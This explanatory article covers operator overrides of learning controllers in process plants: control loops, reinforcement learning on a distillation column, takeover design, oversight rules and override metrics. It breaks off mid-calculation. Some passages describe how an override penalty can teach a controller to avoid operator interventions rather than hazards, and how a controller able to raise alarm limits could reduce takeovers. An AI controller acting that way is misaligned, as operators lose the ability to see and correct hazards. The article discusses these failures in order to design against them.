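# Operator Overrides of Learning Controllers: Safety Mechanism, Training Data and Measure of Trust

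## What operator overrides are and what a learning controller takes from them

An operator override is any act by which the person in charge of an industrial process replaces or restricts what an automatic controller would have done. It can be as small as narrowing a limit or as large as a takeover, in which the operator sets the valves directly for a time. Refineries and chemical plants run around the clock under automatic control, but the control consultant Boder observes in *Switching off* that operators at most sites have the final say over whether an advanced controller stays on.

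When a controller learns from plant data, an operator override still serves to protect the plant, but it also changes the data the controller will learn from. The override gives some information about how well the controller was doing, though this is often hard to interpret.

### A distillation column and its loops

Distillation separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. At the bottom of a distillation column, a steam-heated vessel called the reboiler boils the liquid. The vapor rises through a stack of trays, losing its heavier component on the way, and condenses at the top, where part of it leaves as product and the rest flows back down as reflux. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a ten-tray column that separates acetone from isopropanol. In normal running, 73.2 kmol/h leave the top at 94% acetone and 26.8 kmol/h leave the bottom at 4%. If the reboiler gets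 too little steam, acetone escapes with the bottoms. Too much steam wastes energy or floods the column, meaning that the rising vapor holds liquid up on the trays and separation fails.

A feedback loop keeps the steam right. A sensor measures the temperature near the bottom, a controller compares it with the setpoint (the target value), and the controller moves the steam valve to close the gap. Most such controllers belong to the PID family, named for its proportional, integral and derivative terms. The simulated column uses the first two:

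u = b + K·e + I

In this equation, u is the output to the valve, b its normal value, e the setpoint minus the measurement, K a gain, and I a running sum of past errors. In the bottom-temperature loop, a constant error takes nine minutes to add as much to the output through I as it adds immediately through K·e. The loop does not respond to errors below 0.3 kelvin, recalculates every minute and takes about 15 minutes to settle after a setpoint change. A column operator who corrects the steam has to wait to see the result, unlike a driver correcting the steering, who sees it almost immediately.

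Many columns use a cascade of two loops, in which the temperature controller resets the setpoint of a steam-flow controller instead of moving the valve directly. The steam-flow controller then moves the valve. The trade magazine *Chemical Engineering* reports that this generally gives a far smoother response.

Every loop has an automatic mode, in which the controller sets its own output, and a manual mode, in which the output stays where the operator puts it. Suppose the operator of a column with a cascade sees the bottom temperature climbing, distrusts the controller's response and takes the reboiler's steam flow out of automatic. The steam valve then stays at, say, 45% open until the operator moves it. The temperature controller acts only through the steam flow, so a new temperature setpoint no longer changes the steam.

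For some minutes after the return to automatic, the controller's output still reflects the operator's choice, even though the records label it automatic. The controllers that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated restart with I = u(manual) − b − K·e, which keeps the valve from jumping by making the first automatic output equal to the operator's last one.

### Model predictive control and the historian

Above the basic loops, many plants run model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the process to repeatedly optimize its moves over a future horizon, subject to limits. It adjusts some quantities, called manipulated variables, to hold others, called controlled variables, at a target or within limits. Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou (2009) explain in *MPC* that the manipulated variables are typically the setpoints of PID loops, although an MPC can also drive a valve directly. On the column, it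 might adjust the setpoints for bottom temperature and reflux to hold both product purities and keep the pressure drop below the level that signals flooding.

The basic loops run every few seconds or faster, the MPC runs every 30 seconds to two minutes, and the planning layer above it works over hours or days. At each run, the MPC corrects its predictions against the latest measurements, finds the best steady operating point that the limits allow, and calculates a series of moves toward it. It carries out only the first move before it starts again.

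*Control in the Process Industries* (Craig, Aldrich and colleagues, 2011) found that PID loops were still dominant and that model predictive control (MPC) had been standard in various industries since the 1980s. Running a plant near its limits is more profitable. Boder compares an MPC to cruise control set at 69 mph on a 70 mph road, because the controller varies less than a person would and can run closer to the constraint. The operator then watches a column run with less margin than most people would leave.

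A learning controller can occupy the same position. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes learned components that supply the setpoints in place of an optimizer, or the control law in place of an MPC.

Such a controller usually learns from the historian, the database that stores the plant's measurements, modes and operator actions over time. For the takeover above, the historian would show a mode flag changing from automatic to manual, a step in the valve position and a fall in temperature over the next quarter of an hour. The operator's reason may not be recorded anywhere.

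### The kinds of override

Operators can intervene in several ways short of taking direct control of the valve. The table lists interventions from mildest to strongest, using the column as the example.

| Override | What the operator does | What the controller can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint change | Enters a different target for the bottom temperature | Pursue the new target with every variable it has |
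| Limit clamp | Narrows the allowed range of the temperature setpoint from 345–365 K to 354–356 K | Move that setpoint by a degree or so either way |
| Dropping one variable | Removes the temperature setpoint from the MPC's list | Work with the variables that remain, such as reflux |
| Manual mode | Sets the steam valve by hand | Nothing with the steam; the other loops continue |
| Controller off | Switches the whole MPC off | Nothing; the basic loops hold their setpoints |

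The order is only approximate, since many mild overrides can add up to a strong one. Boder visited a refinery's catalytic cracker where the optimizer had been off for quite a while. Over time, the operators had clamped most of the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, until the optimizer had no freedom left. Boder calls this the most common problem with multivariable controllers. A controller in that condition still counts as running until somebody switches it off. Operators also often switch off a large controller entirely when only one part of it works badly, because isolating the fault is more work.

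Site policy also affects which overrides occur. Most plants let operators change limits and drop variables. A few lock most limits, so operators who are unhappy with the controller can do little except switch it off, and the records show that instead of a more specific change.

Dictating a setpoint and taking over an actuator change the control problem in different ways. *Fixed-point Based Hierarchical MPC Control Design For a Cryogenic Refrigerator* (2017) describes both for a plant where a coordinating controller picks setpoints r to minimize an estimated cost J(r). If the operator dictates one setpoint, the coordinator solves the same problem with the added constraint that this setpoint equals the operator's value. If the operator takes over an actuator, the local controller loses an input, and the operator's valve position becomes an outside signal acting on it. The paper treats the result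 as a new control structure that needs its own tuning and could lose stability, though it does not simulate the case. A learning controller also loses its input during a takeover, so the steam flow it proposes has no effect on the column.

Manual operation is most intense during startups, transitions and abnormal conditions, according to McMillan in *How Do You Handle Manual Operations in Industrial Process Control?* *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) notes that plants also leave advanced loops in manual during routine operation. The manual hours are not a random sample of the plant's operation, which biases whatever a controller learns from the remaining hours.

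### Automatic trips

Safety interlocks can also take control of the steam away from a controller, without an operator's decision. An interlock monitors one quantity and forces a fixed response when that quantity crosses a threshold. On the column that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated, one interlock shuts off both the bottoms flow and the steam when the liquid inventory in the reboiler is 12.08 kmol or less. It stays latched until the inventory has risen above 12.7 kmol and a reset request arrives. When the column pressure reaches 1.35 bar, another interlock stops the feed and the steam, opens the cooling water fully and shuts down the plant.

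A trip and an operator closing the valve look the same on a chart of steam flow alone. The simulator distinguishes them by keeping four versions of every command: the basic controller's request, the command after supervisory changes, the command after the interlocks, and the input the plant receives after any equipment faults. A learning controller needs at least the first and last of these, the proposed action and the executed action. The two versions in between show whether a person, an interlock or a stuck valve caused the difference.

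"Override" can also refer to actions that no operator chooses, and these are not operator overrides. Vyas and Mercangöz use the word for what an interlock imposes. Control engineers also use "override control" to describe automatic selectors passing an actuator from one controller to another. In *Model based MIN/MAX override control of centrifugal compressor systems* (2023), for example, a limit controller can displace the main one to keep a compressor out of surge, a damaging reversal of flow.

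### Reinforcement learning on the column

Reinforcement learning trains a controller on the consequences of actions. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) defines its terms for process engineers. The state x describes the process at one moment, including temperatures, levels and flows. The action u is the controller's next move, such as a new steam-flow setpoint. Each step is followed by a reward r, which process engineers often define as the negative of a quantity to be minimized, such as setpoint error or energy use. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The action value Q(x, u) is the expected total of future rewards after action u in state x if the policy chooses every later action. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less in this total.

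Some methods wait for a complete episode before they update their estimates. That suits a batch reactor, but a column may run for years, and Bloor and colleagues judge such methods impractical for continuous processes. The alternative is to update after every step. Q-learning, the best-known method of this type, moves its estimate by a fraction α of the latest prediction error:

Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + α [r + γ max Q(x′, u′) − Q(x, u)]

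The next state is x′, and the maximum is over all the actions u′ available there. A related method, SARSA, drops the maximum and uses the value of the action actually taken next.

This small change separates off-policy from on-policy learning, and it matters a good deal once an operator can intervene. Suppose the operator takes over the steam valve one minute after the controller's move. If the learner treats the operator's action as the next one, SARSA values the move by what follows while the operator is in control, so its estimates describe the controller and the operator together. Q-learning values the same move as if the best available action came next, whatever the operator did. In principle, its estimates therefore describe the controller alone, but they are guaranteed to converge to the right values only if the learner tries enough different actions, which may be too costly or impractical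 on a working plant.

Both methods fail if the records contain the action the controller proposed instead of the one the operator applied. Suppose the controller proposes 10 t/h of steam, the operator holds the flow at 8 t/h, and the bottom temperature drops. If the training data pair that drop with the proposed action, the controller learns that 10 t/h of steam cools the column.

Offline training uses stored data and takes no new actions on the plant. Online fine-tuning continues training while the controller runs. Off-policy methods can learn from actions chosen by operators or an older controller, so they can in principle use years of historian data from the column.

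A controller can also be trained on a simulator, without experimenting on the plant. At the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan, operators of a butadiene column used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article sponsored by the controller's supplier, Yokogawa, engineers trained the controller on a simulator they had built from plant data. For six months operators then reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. Each refusal gave much the same information as an override, at no risk to the column. In January and February 2022 the controller ran the valves itself for 35 days without a manual takeover. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of field testing, and by 2026 it had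 been in use for more than four years.

### Why overrides are hard to learn from

The simplest way to handle overrides is to cut the manual periods out of the data and train on the rest, but this throws away information. Boder gives a missing constraint as one of the common reasons that controllers are switched off. This is a limit that the operators watch and the controller does not contain, and the takeover may be the only record of it. The takeover also prevents anyone from learning whether the column would have flooded without it.

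The obvious remedy is to deduct something from the reward for every override. The trouble with it shows up when the probability of an override is split by whether a real hazard was present:

P(override) = P(hazard) × P(override | hazard) + P(no hazard) × P(override | no hazard)

The deduction depends only on the left-hand side. Designers hope that training will lower it by reducing P(hazard), but reducing P(override | hazard) lowers it just as much, and the column then reaches the same hazardous states with fewer interventions from the operator. Suppose an abrupt policy brings the column close to flooding twice a month, each time with a temperature swing that the operator catches. A gradual policy does so four times a month, and the operator catches one. The abrupt policy incurs deductions for two overrides and the gradual policy for one, so training favors the more dangerous policy, and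 the controller learns to avoid overrides instead of hazards.

The last term can penalize a sound controller. Boder has seen operators switch one off because they preferred to run the unit themselves or had missed the training. A penalty for those overrides pushes the controller toward the habits of a particular shift.

A low override count does not necessarily mean that operators trust the controller. The count for the 35 days was zero, but in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the Yokkaichi staff recalls several calls during that time from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, though they later grew comfortable with it. Yokogawa does not report what answer they got.

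Even with overrides left out of the reward, an on-policy learner can come to avoid the operator, because the operator's interventions are part of the behavior whose value it estimates. If takeovers tend to reduce production, the learner will assign a low value to the states in which they occur, whether or not the column was ever in danger there.

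## Designing the takeover and recording it

A takeover begins when the operator notices a problem and switches the valve to a fallback controller or to manual control. The learning controller resumes control later, ideally under conditions the designers specified in advance. A poorly designed handover can disturb the column more than the fault that prompted it.

### Handing over without a jump

A vendor's manual, Ai-OPs' *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes a typical arrangement. A selector block sends the valve the output of either the learning controller or a fallback, which can be an ordinary PID loop. The operator switches the selector from a panel that shows which controller is active. Plant logic can also switch it, for instance when the process moves outside the conditions the model was trained on.

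If the two controllers disagree at the moment of the switch, the valve jumps. Bumpless transfer prevents this by making the incoming controller's first output equal to the outgoing one's last. The simulated column did this once, on the return from manual. A fallback loop has to do it all the time, because nobody knows when the takeover will come. While the learning controller runs, the fallback resets its integral term at every step:

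I = u(executed) − b − K·e

Without this, the fallback keeps adding up an error it cannot correct. Suppose the learning controller holds the column 1 kelvin below the fallback's temperature setpoint for 90 minutes. In the simulated temperature loop, I would grow by K·e every nine minutes, reaching an increase of ten times K·e. At the takeover, the steam valve would open much further than a 1-kelvin error requires.

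A bumpless transfer can still leave the plant in an unsafe state, because the fallback starts from the learning controller's last output, which may be what the operator objected to. If too much steam has brought the column close to flooding, the steam flow will still be too high right after the transfer. The fallback therefore needs its own safe setpoint and a ramp toward it. If there is no time for a ramp, an interlock should cut the steam at once, even though the flow will change abruptly.

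A neural network has no integral term to reset when the operator returns control to it. Ai-OPs instead gives the network the final output to the valve as one of its inputs, so that it learns during training to continue from wherever the valve is. This is a weaker guarantee than the formula because it depends on how well the training covered starts from different valve positions. It would be sensible to also limit the size of the network's first few moves.

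The Ai-OPs selector lets control return to the model only if the model is in a good state and its connection is live. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, also required a person's consent. They tested a learning controller on the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building, where a rule-based controller was the default. Control went back to the rules automatically if the learning controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. The researchers and Trane, the building-management company, could also switch the learning controller off by hand, and Trane then had to flip a switch before it could run again.

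Requiring a person to make the switch keeps the plant from alternating between controllers while a fault comes and goes. On the column, the written conditions for switching might be that the pressure drop has stayed below its alarm limit for 30 minutes, about twice the temperature loop's settling time, and that the proposed steam flow is within a few percent of the current one.

Luo and colleagues alternated the two controllers daily for three months at each site to compare their energy use. This also meant that the fallback ran regularly. A fallback that has been idle for a year may no longer suit the plant, and nobody will find out until the takeover.

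### Google's data-center cooling controller

The best-known deployed design that lets operators take back control comes from Google's data centers. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had a system that only recommended cooling settings. Jim Gao, who led the work, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning* that operators grew tired of checking their email about every 15 minutes and entering the settings by hand.

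Its successor controlled the cooling directly, as Gamble and Gao (2018) describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and sent the best permissible combination from the cloud to the site. Operators could turn off AI control at any time, and the site's existing rules then ran the cooling.

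The design had eight safety mechanisms. Two screened actions before they were carried out. An uncertainty estimate removed low-confidence actions, and the cloud and the site each checked the rest against their own limits. Another two, continuous monitoring and constant communication between cloud and site, operated while the system ran. The other four were for taking control away from the AI: an automatic failover to a neutral state, a smooth transfer, backup rules, and a human override that superseded any AI action.

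Gamble and Gao report that efficiency gains rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. They do not report how often operators used the exit or how the cooling behaved when they did. The case shows that a large company was willing to run critical equipment this way, but not how well the takeovers worked.

Gao co-founded a company in 2019 to bring the approach to other industries, according to Phaidra's *Built on operational expertise*. Data Center Knowledge's *Alums From Google's DeepMind Want to Bring AI Energy Controls* reported in July 2022 that DeepMind's AI had managed the temperature controls in Google's data centers for several years. Luo and colleagues, many of them from DeepMind or Google, adapted the core algorithm for their two buildings and cut energy use by 9% in one and 13% in the other.

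*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the 40% saving Google reported in 2016 has been criticized for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures may be a poor guide to what other sites can save. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the Google controller as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it might have been predictive control. Luo and colleagues call their own reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to Google's, which is some evidence that Google's controller did use reinforcement learning, though the exit would work the same with either method.

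Cooling plants run at a similar pace to the column, with a decision every few minutes and effects that last longer. But they usually have an easier fallback, because an operator who is unsure can often cool more than necessary and pay for the extra energy. On the column, too little steam and too much both do harm, so neither adding nor cutting steam is always safe.

### Keeping the exit out of the learner's reach

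Reinforcement learning favors whatever actions raise the reward, including ones the designers did not mean to make available. Suppose the column's controller can adjust alarm limits as well as steam. Raising the limit on pressure drop leads to fewer alarms, fewer takeovers and more production, so training may well reinforce it, even if nobody designed the controller to resist its operators.

The mode switch, alarm limits, interlocks, operator's display and override log should therefore sit in the plant's own control system, where the learning controller has no write permission. Google ran the AI in the cloud and the backup rules on site, which had the further advantage that a crash or a lost connection would not necessarily disable both.

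Separation blocks only the controller's direct influence on what the operator sees. The controller still affects what the operator sees by acting on the plant, and a later section covers how it can learn to avoid overrides that way.

The design also needs a rule for learning during a takeover. The simplest is to freeze learning, so that the controller does not update on data from that period. The alternative is to keep the data and mark them, so that methods that can use the operator's corrections still have them. A frozen controller should still calculate and log the actions it would have taken, because they cannot otherwise be compared with the operator's.

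Either rule has to cover some time before the takeover. Luo and colleagues trained their controller to predict average power use over the 15 minutes after each action. With that target, the score for an action taken five minutes before a takeover reflects five minutes of automatic control and ten minutes of control by someone else. The mark should therefore start 15 minutes before the takeover. It should also extend past the return to automatic control, because the plant still carries the effects of the takeover. Luo and colleagues dropped the two hours after every handover when they compared the two controllers.

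### Free or locked limits

Operators who distrust a controller may not need to take over from it if they can narrow the limits within which it acts. Boder describes two schools of thought on whether operators should be able to change those limits.

Most sites leave operators free to change the controller's limits, which lets good operators be creative and think about which constraints matter at the moment. But operators can also tighten the limits gradually until the controller has no freedom left, as happened with the refinery optimizer. If a site locks all but the essential limits, nobody can do this, and when operators switch the controller off, the engineers have to fix the actual problem. But good operators then have less room to use their judgment. Boder thinks the better choice depends on the site and its operators.

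A learning controller adds a reason to let operators narrow individual limits, because a narrowed limit shows which variable worried the operator and a shutdown does not. But limits can also interact. The controller that Luo and colleagues tested had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on measured quantities, and some combinations left it with no permissible action, which returned control to the rule-based controller. In a plant built this way, an operator who narrows one limit too many can trigger a takeover without intending to. The researchers also found several cases where the constraints forbade the learning controller from doing things the rule-based controller was already doing, and they worked with Trane to relax those constraints.

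One compromise is to lock the few limits that protect equipment, let operators change the rest, and have each change expire at the end of the shift unless somebody renews it. Operators might renew changes out of habit, so a site would have to check whether the compromise reduces clamping.

### Oversight law and guidance

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to build them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. On a column, that should mean halting the learning controller while the fallback keeps the column running, because stopping the whole column has its own risks.

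The duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same date for the obligations in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Article 14.

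Many industrial controllers will probably fall outside it. The Act's critical-infrastructure category covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic, and in critical digital infrastructure. A controller that saves steam on an acetone column is unlikely to qualify. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that, under the amendment, the Act no longer applies directly to products covered by the EU's Machinery Regulation, although the European Commission can set AI requirements for them under that regulation.

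Plants that the Act does not cover can use *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. This is voluntary guidance by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate's ACSC, which is CISA's counterpart, and partner agencies, including some from five other countries. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025), a co-author, announced it on December 3, 2025.

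CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They also recommend thresholds at which control defaults to non-AI systems, and a failsafe that reverts to traditional automation or manual control. Vendor contracts should specify when the plant can disable AI features. Nobody can approve every move of a controller that acts each minute, but the agencies describe intervention points, such as a safety threshold or a reading from an alternative sensor, that bring a person in.

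### When a takeover does not make the plant safe

A stop button helps only if the operator sees the problem in time. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. When Google's system only gave advice, operators handled every recommendation before it took effect. Once the system had direct control, they only supervised it, and people who supervise reliable automation tend to watch it less closely.

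Advanced control can also shorten the time an operator has to respond. In *Under the Hood with MPC* (Hebert, 2012), the systems integrator Richard McCormick says that MPC removes the safety cushion between the process and its real constraints. Suppose the column's pressure drop is rising by 1 mbar a minute. An operator who keeps 20 mbar of margin has 20 minutes to notice the rise, find the cause and correct it before the column floods, but only five minutes if a controller runs the column with 5 mbar of margin. An alarm based on the predicted time to the limit would give more warning than one based on the limit itself.

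Operators also lose skill without practice. The Center for Operator Performance commissioned James Henry of Lamar University to measure how quickly this happens, and the center's founder, Dave Strobhar, described the results in Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023). Henry trained engineering students for about three weeks to run a debutanizer, a distillation column that separates butane from heavier liquids. The students then spent periods of different lengths with advanced control on or off. After one week with it on, they had lost about 10% of their skill. After two weeks, their accuracy had fallen from about 60% to about 30%, where it stayed even when advanced control ran for up to six weeks.

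Strobhar does not give the number of students or explain how Henry scored accuracy. Strobhar expects working operators to perform better than the students but to show a similar pattern. If they do, the learning controller's 35-day run at Yokkaichi was more than long enough for most of the loss in accuracy to occur. The starting level also matters, because even the freshly trained students reached only 60%.

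Some plants switch advanced control off for a week at a time to keep operators in practice. Strobhar considers this expensive and suggests that an hour per shift might work, though there were no data on the right interval. The center planned to study simulators, short lessons and better displays. McCormick prefers high-fidelity simulators but said in 2012 that most users could not afford them. Until a plant has a workable way to keep operators in practice, it is safer for the controller to hand over to an automatic fallback than directly to the operator.

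Operators can also mistake a good decision for an error. When Gao and the operators at a data center in Iowa first saw the AI's recommendations, they thought it had learned the wrong thing. They tried the recommendations anyway, and energy use fell. In a building described by Luo and colleagues, the supply water had to stay at or below 45°F, but the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the supply sensor. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which delivered water at 45°F. An operator who saw only the setpoint and the limit could reasonably have taken over, even though the controller was right.

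On a column, a wrong diagnosis can do more damage. Flooding spoils the separation, so acetone can reach the bottom and lower the temperature there. An operator who mistakes this for a lack of steam will open the steam valve and make the flooding worse. This is why the interlocks have to stay active in manual mode. Boder adds that operators have sometimes caused the controller's poor performance themselves, by making changes without realizing their effects.

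### The override record

An engineer reading the record months later must be able to tell a well-judged takeover from a late or mistaken one. The table lists eight fields, filled in for an invented takeover on the column.

| Field | What to store | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end, on the historian's clock | March 3, 02:14 to 03:02 |
| Mode | Modes of the loop and the learning controller, before and during | Steam flow: automatic, then manual. Learning controller: active, then standby with learning frozen |
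| Proposed action | The learning controller's request at every step, including during the takeover | Steam flow of 10.2 t/h at 02:14, rising to 10.4 t/h at 02:20 |
| Executed action | What reached the plant, in the same units | Valve at 41%, giving 9.1 t/h |
| Who acted | The person, controller or interlock, each with its own identity | Column operator, night shift |
| Stated reason | A choice from a short list, plus free text | Suspected hazard: "Pressure drop climbing and it keeps adding steam" |
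| Alarms | Every alarm around the takeover, with times | High pressure drop, on at 02:09, off at 02:27 |
| Return to automatic | Who returned it, the conditions met, and the first action afterward | Same operator; pressure drop below its alarm limit for 35 minutes; 9.2 t/h |

The alarm came five minutes before the takeover, so this operator reacted to it rather than anticipating it. The proposed steam flow kept rising after the takeover, which supports the operator's complaint but does not prove that the column would have flooded.

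The controller's command is a steam flow, but the operator sets a valve position, so the two are in different units. Without the measured flow, nobody can compare them, and a learner may train on the wrong one.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging AI decisions under an identity distinct from any ordinary machine or user. If the learning controller writes setpoints through an operator's login, its own setpoint changes will later look like overrides.

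Operators are busy during a takeover, so the system should ask for the reason when they return the loop to automatic. The list of reasons should include practice, maintenance, personal preference and "not sure", because operators also switch controllers off when nothing is wrong. If the list contained only faults, every takeover would count against the controller. The entry records what the operator believed at the time, so any later finding about the cause should go in a separate field.

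The same form can record a limit clamp, with the old and new limits in place of the two actions. The end time stays blank until someone restores the old range. A weekly list of records with no end time would have shown the refinery's engineers how the remaining clamps were narrowing their optimizer's range.

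## Calculating time in automatic and override rates

Engineers must convert mode flags and override records into percentages and rates to compare two controllers or two months. Toivanen (2016), in *Implementation of performance assessment tool for multivariable, model-predictive controller*, notes that there is no standard way to monitor MPC performance. Two plants can therefore count different hours and report the same percentage. The definitions in the table remove most of this ambiguity.

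| Indicator | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Time in normal mode, for one loop | Hours in the intended mode with the output in use ÷ hours the process needed the loop |
| Service factor, for an advanced controller | Hours switched on ÷ hours available |
| Effective utilization | Hours on and unclamped, added up over all manipulated variables ÷ (number of manipulated variables × hours available) |
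| Override rate | Overrides that began in automatic ÷ hours in automatic |
| Time to first override | Hours from switching on to the first override; a run that ended some other way counts as "at least" its length |
| Length of takeovers | Hours from the switch to manual to the return to automatic; report the median and the longest |

### Which hours count

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2020) suggests exporting data for a single loop, such as a week of one-minute readings, and scoring each minute. A minute scores 0 if the loop was in manual or its status showed that its output was not in use, and 1 otherwise. The average is the fraction of time the loop spent in normal mode, which AIChE calls its service factor. The status check matters for a cascade like the one on the column, where the temperature controller may still show automatic after the operator has put the steam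 flow controller in manual.

A loop's normal mode is not always automatic. Control Station's *Why Are Control Loops Operated in Manual Mode?* gives the example of loops that should take their setpoints from an MPC. Operators who lack confidence in the MPC may switch those loops to plain automatic, a change that would not show up in a count of manual hours alone.

AIChE rates a loop as good if it is in automatic more than 90% of the time and poor if less than 50%, but makes an exception for loops that a plant needs only occasionally. Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, mention a bypass flow controller that runs only during startup. Measured over a whole year, it would score close to zero even though it was working as intended, so the denominator should include only the startup hours.

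The same reasoning applies to an advanced controller. Suppose an MPC was on for 616 hours of a 744-hour month, and the unit was shut down for 44 hours. Its service factor is 616 ÷ 700 = 88%. Counting the shutdown, when there was nothing to control, would lower it to 83%. Desborough and Miller note that plants do not usually run MPC while a unit is starting up or shutting down, so those hours belong in the denominator only if the controller was designed to handle them.

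Upset hours belong in the denominator, even if engineers consider them abnormal. If the MPC was off during 40 hours of upsets and the engineers dropped those hours, the service factor would rise to 93%, but it would exclude the periods when operators most needed a working controller. It is safer to define availability by a process measurement, such as a minimum feed flow, and to fix the rule before calculating anything. Hours lost to a network failure also count as available hours, because the plant was running without its controller, but the failure is not an override.

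### Allowing for clamped variables

Control Engineering's *Understanding the critical role of metrics for advanced process controls* warns against treating a high service factor as a sign of good performance, because controllers often stay on while performing badly. Oil & Gas Journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (2008) recommends a measure for advanced process control (APC) called effective utilization, which reflects how much freedom the controller has left.

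Suppose that operators had clamped three of the MPC's eight manipulated variables for the whole month. The other five were free whenever the controller was on:

effective utilization = (5 × 616) ÷ (8 × 700) = 3,080 ÷ 5,600 = 55%

This simple calculation treats all variables as equally important. Oil & Gas Journal suggests weighting them, which can change the result a good deal. If the three clamped variables accounted for 60% of the benefit the plant expected from the controller, the weighted figure would be 0.40 × 88%, or 35%.

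A site also has to decide when narrowed limits count as a clamp. The operator who narrowed the column's temperature setpoint from 345–365 K to 354–356 K left 10% of the original range. The site could treat anything at or below 10% as clamped, or give the variable partial credit in proportion to the range left. Either rule is defensible, but changing the rule halfway through the year would look like a change in the operators' behavior.

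Oil & Gas Journal also counts a variable at its limit as ineffective. That seems too strict for an MPC, which often holds a variable at a limit on purpose. The width of the range is a better test for clamping than the variable's position within it. Control Engineering recommends measuring how much the manipulated variables move rather than the controlled variables, which many other things affect. But even a free variable may not need to move much in a quiet week.

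Range width also misses some restrictions on a controller. Desborough and Miller report that operators clamp the size of the moves a controller may make, which leaves the range as wide as before. Tight limits on the controlled variables can similarly immobilize a controller. A sudden fall in movement while the ranges stay wide is therefore worth investigating.

For single loops, Control Global's *New process metric points way through a haze of KPIs* (2025) describes a composite score called overall controller effectiveness. The score is the percentage of time in normal mode multiplied by a percentage for keeping the output within its designed range and another for keeping the measurement near its setpoint. A loop with 90% on each measure gets a score of 73%. The composite is useful for ranking loops, but a drop could come from operators or from a sticking valve, so a study of overrides needs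 the percentage of time in normal mode separately.

### Counting overrides and timing them

The controller in the example was off for 84 hours. If takeovers account for all of that time, the operators might have taken over once for three and a half days, or 168 times for half an hour each. The service factor is 88% either way, so the number and length of takeovers need their own indicators.

An override rate depends heavily on what counts as one override. Control Station's *When Operators Become the Controller* (2026) counts every mode switch, every setpoint change in automatic and every manual change of output, so an operator who switches to manual, moves the valve four times and switches back has intervened six times. This is a reasonable measure of workload, and Control Engineering proposes an industry guideline for interventions per hour at each operator console. For judging a controller,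 it is better to count the whole episode as one takeover, because the four valve movements reflect how hard the column was to run by hand more than how well the controller performed.

Desborough and Miller also count changes to an MPC's limits and cost inputs as interventions, and estimate that operators make hundreds of interventions in a shift. A combined count would hide the takeovers among setpoint changes, many of which simply carry out the day's production plan, so each kind of override should have its own rate. The counts should come from the control system's event log, because one-minute historian data can miss a brief switch to manual.

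The override rate is the number of overrides divided by hours in automatic, since an operator cannot take over from a controller that is already off. If a controller ran for 20 hours in a 700-hour month and operators took over twice, the rate is 0.1 per automatic hour. Dividing by all 700 hours would give 0.003, and the controller that operators used least would appear among the least troublesome. Clamped hours also make the rate misleadingly low, though to a lesser degree, because a controller that can hardly move gives operators little to override. The rate should therefore appear next to the effective utilization.

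Time to first override shows whether trouble comes soon after the controller starts, which might point to a poor handover. Its average is harder to calculate when some runs end without an override, for instance because an interlock trips or the unit shuts down. Suppose three runs ended in overrides after 20, 50 and 80 hours, and two others ended in shutdowns after 200 and 250 hours. Averaging only the first three gives 50 hours, which is too low because it leaves out the two longest runs. If the risk of an override is constant over time, the right estimate of the mean is the total hours across all five runs divided by the number of overrides, 600 ÷ 3 = 200 hours.

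The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, does not assume a constant risk of override. At each override, it multiplies the share of runs still going by the fraction that continued past that point. Here the share falls to 4/5 at 20 hours, 3/5 at 50 hours and 2/5 at 80 hours, so the median time to first override is 80 hours.

Takeover lengths are usually uneven, and a controller left in manual over one weekend by mistake can dominate the mean. The median describes a typical takeover, and the longest one shows whether somebody forgot to switch back. If a takeover is still in progress when the data end, its recorded length is a minimum.

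### How much a small count can show

Suppose operators overrode one version of a controller 12 times in 600 automatic hours and its successor 5 times in 700. The rates are one override per 50 hours and one per 140 hours, a ratio of 2.8. The update seems to have cut the override rate by almost two-thirds.

To see how far chance could explain this, assume that overrides occur independently and at a constant rate for each version. The counts then follow a Poisson distribution, and an approximate 95% interval for the ratio comes from its logarithm:

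ln(2.8) ± 1.96 × √(1/12 + 1/5)

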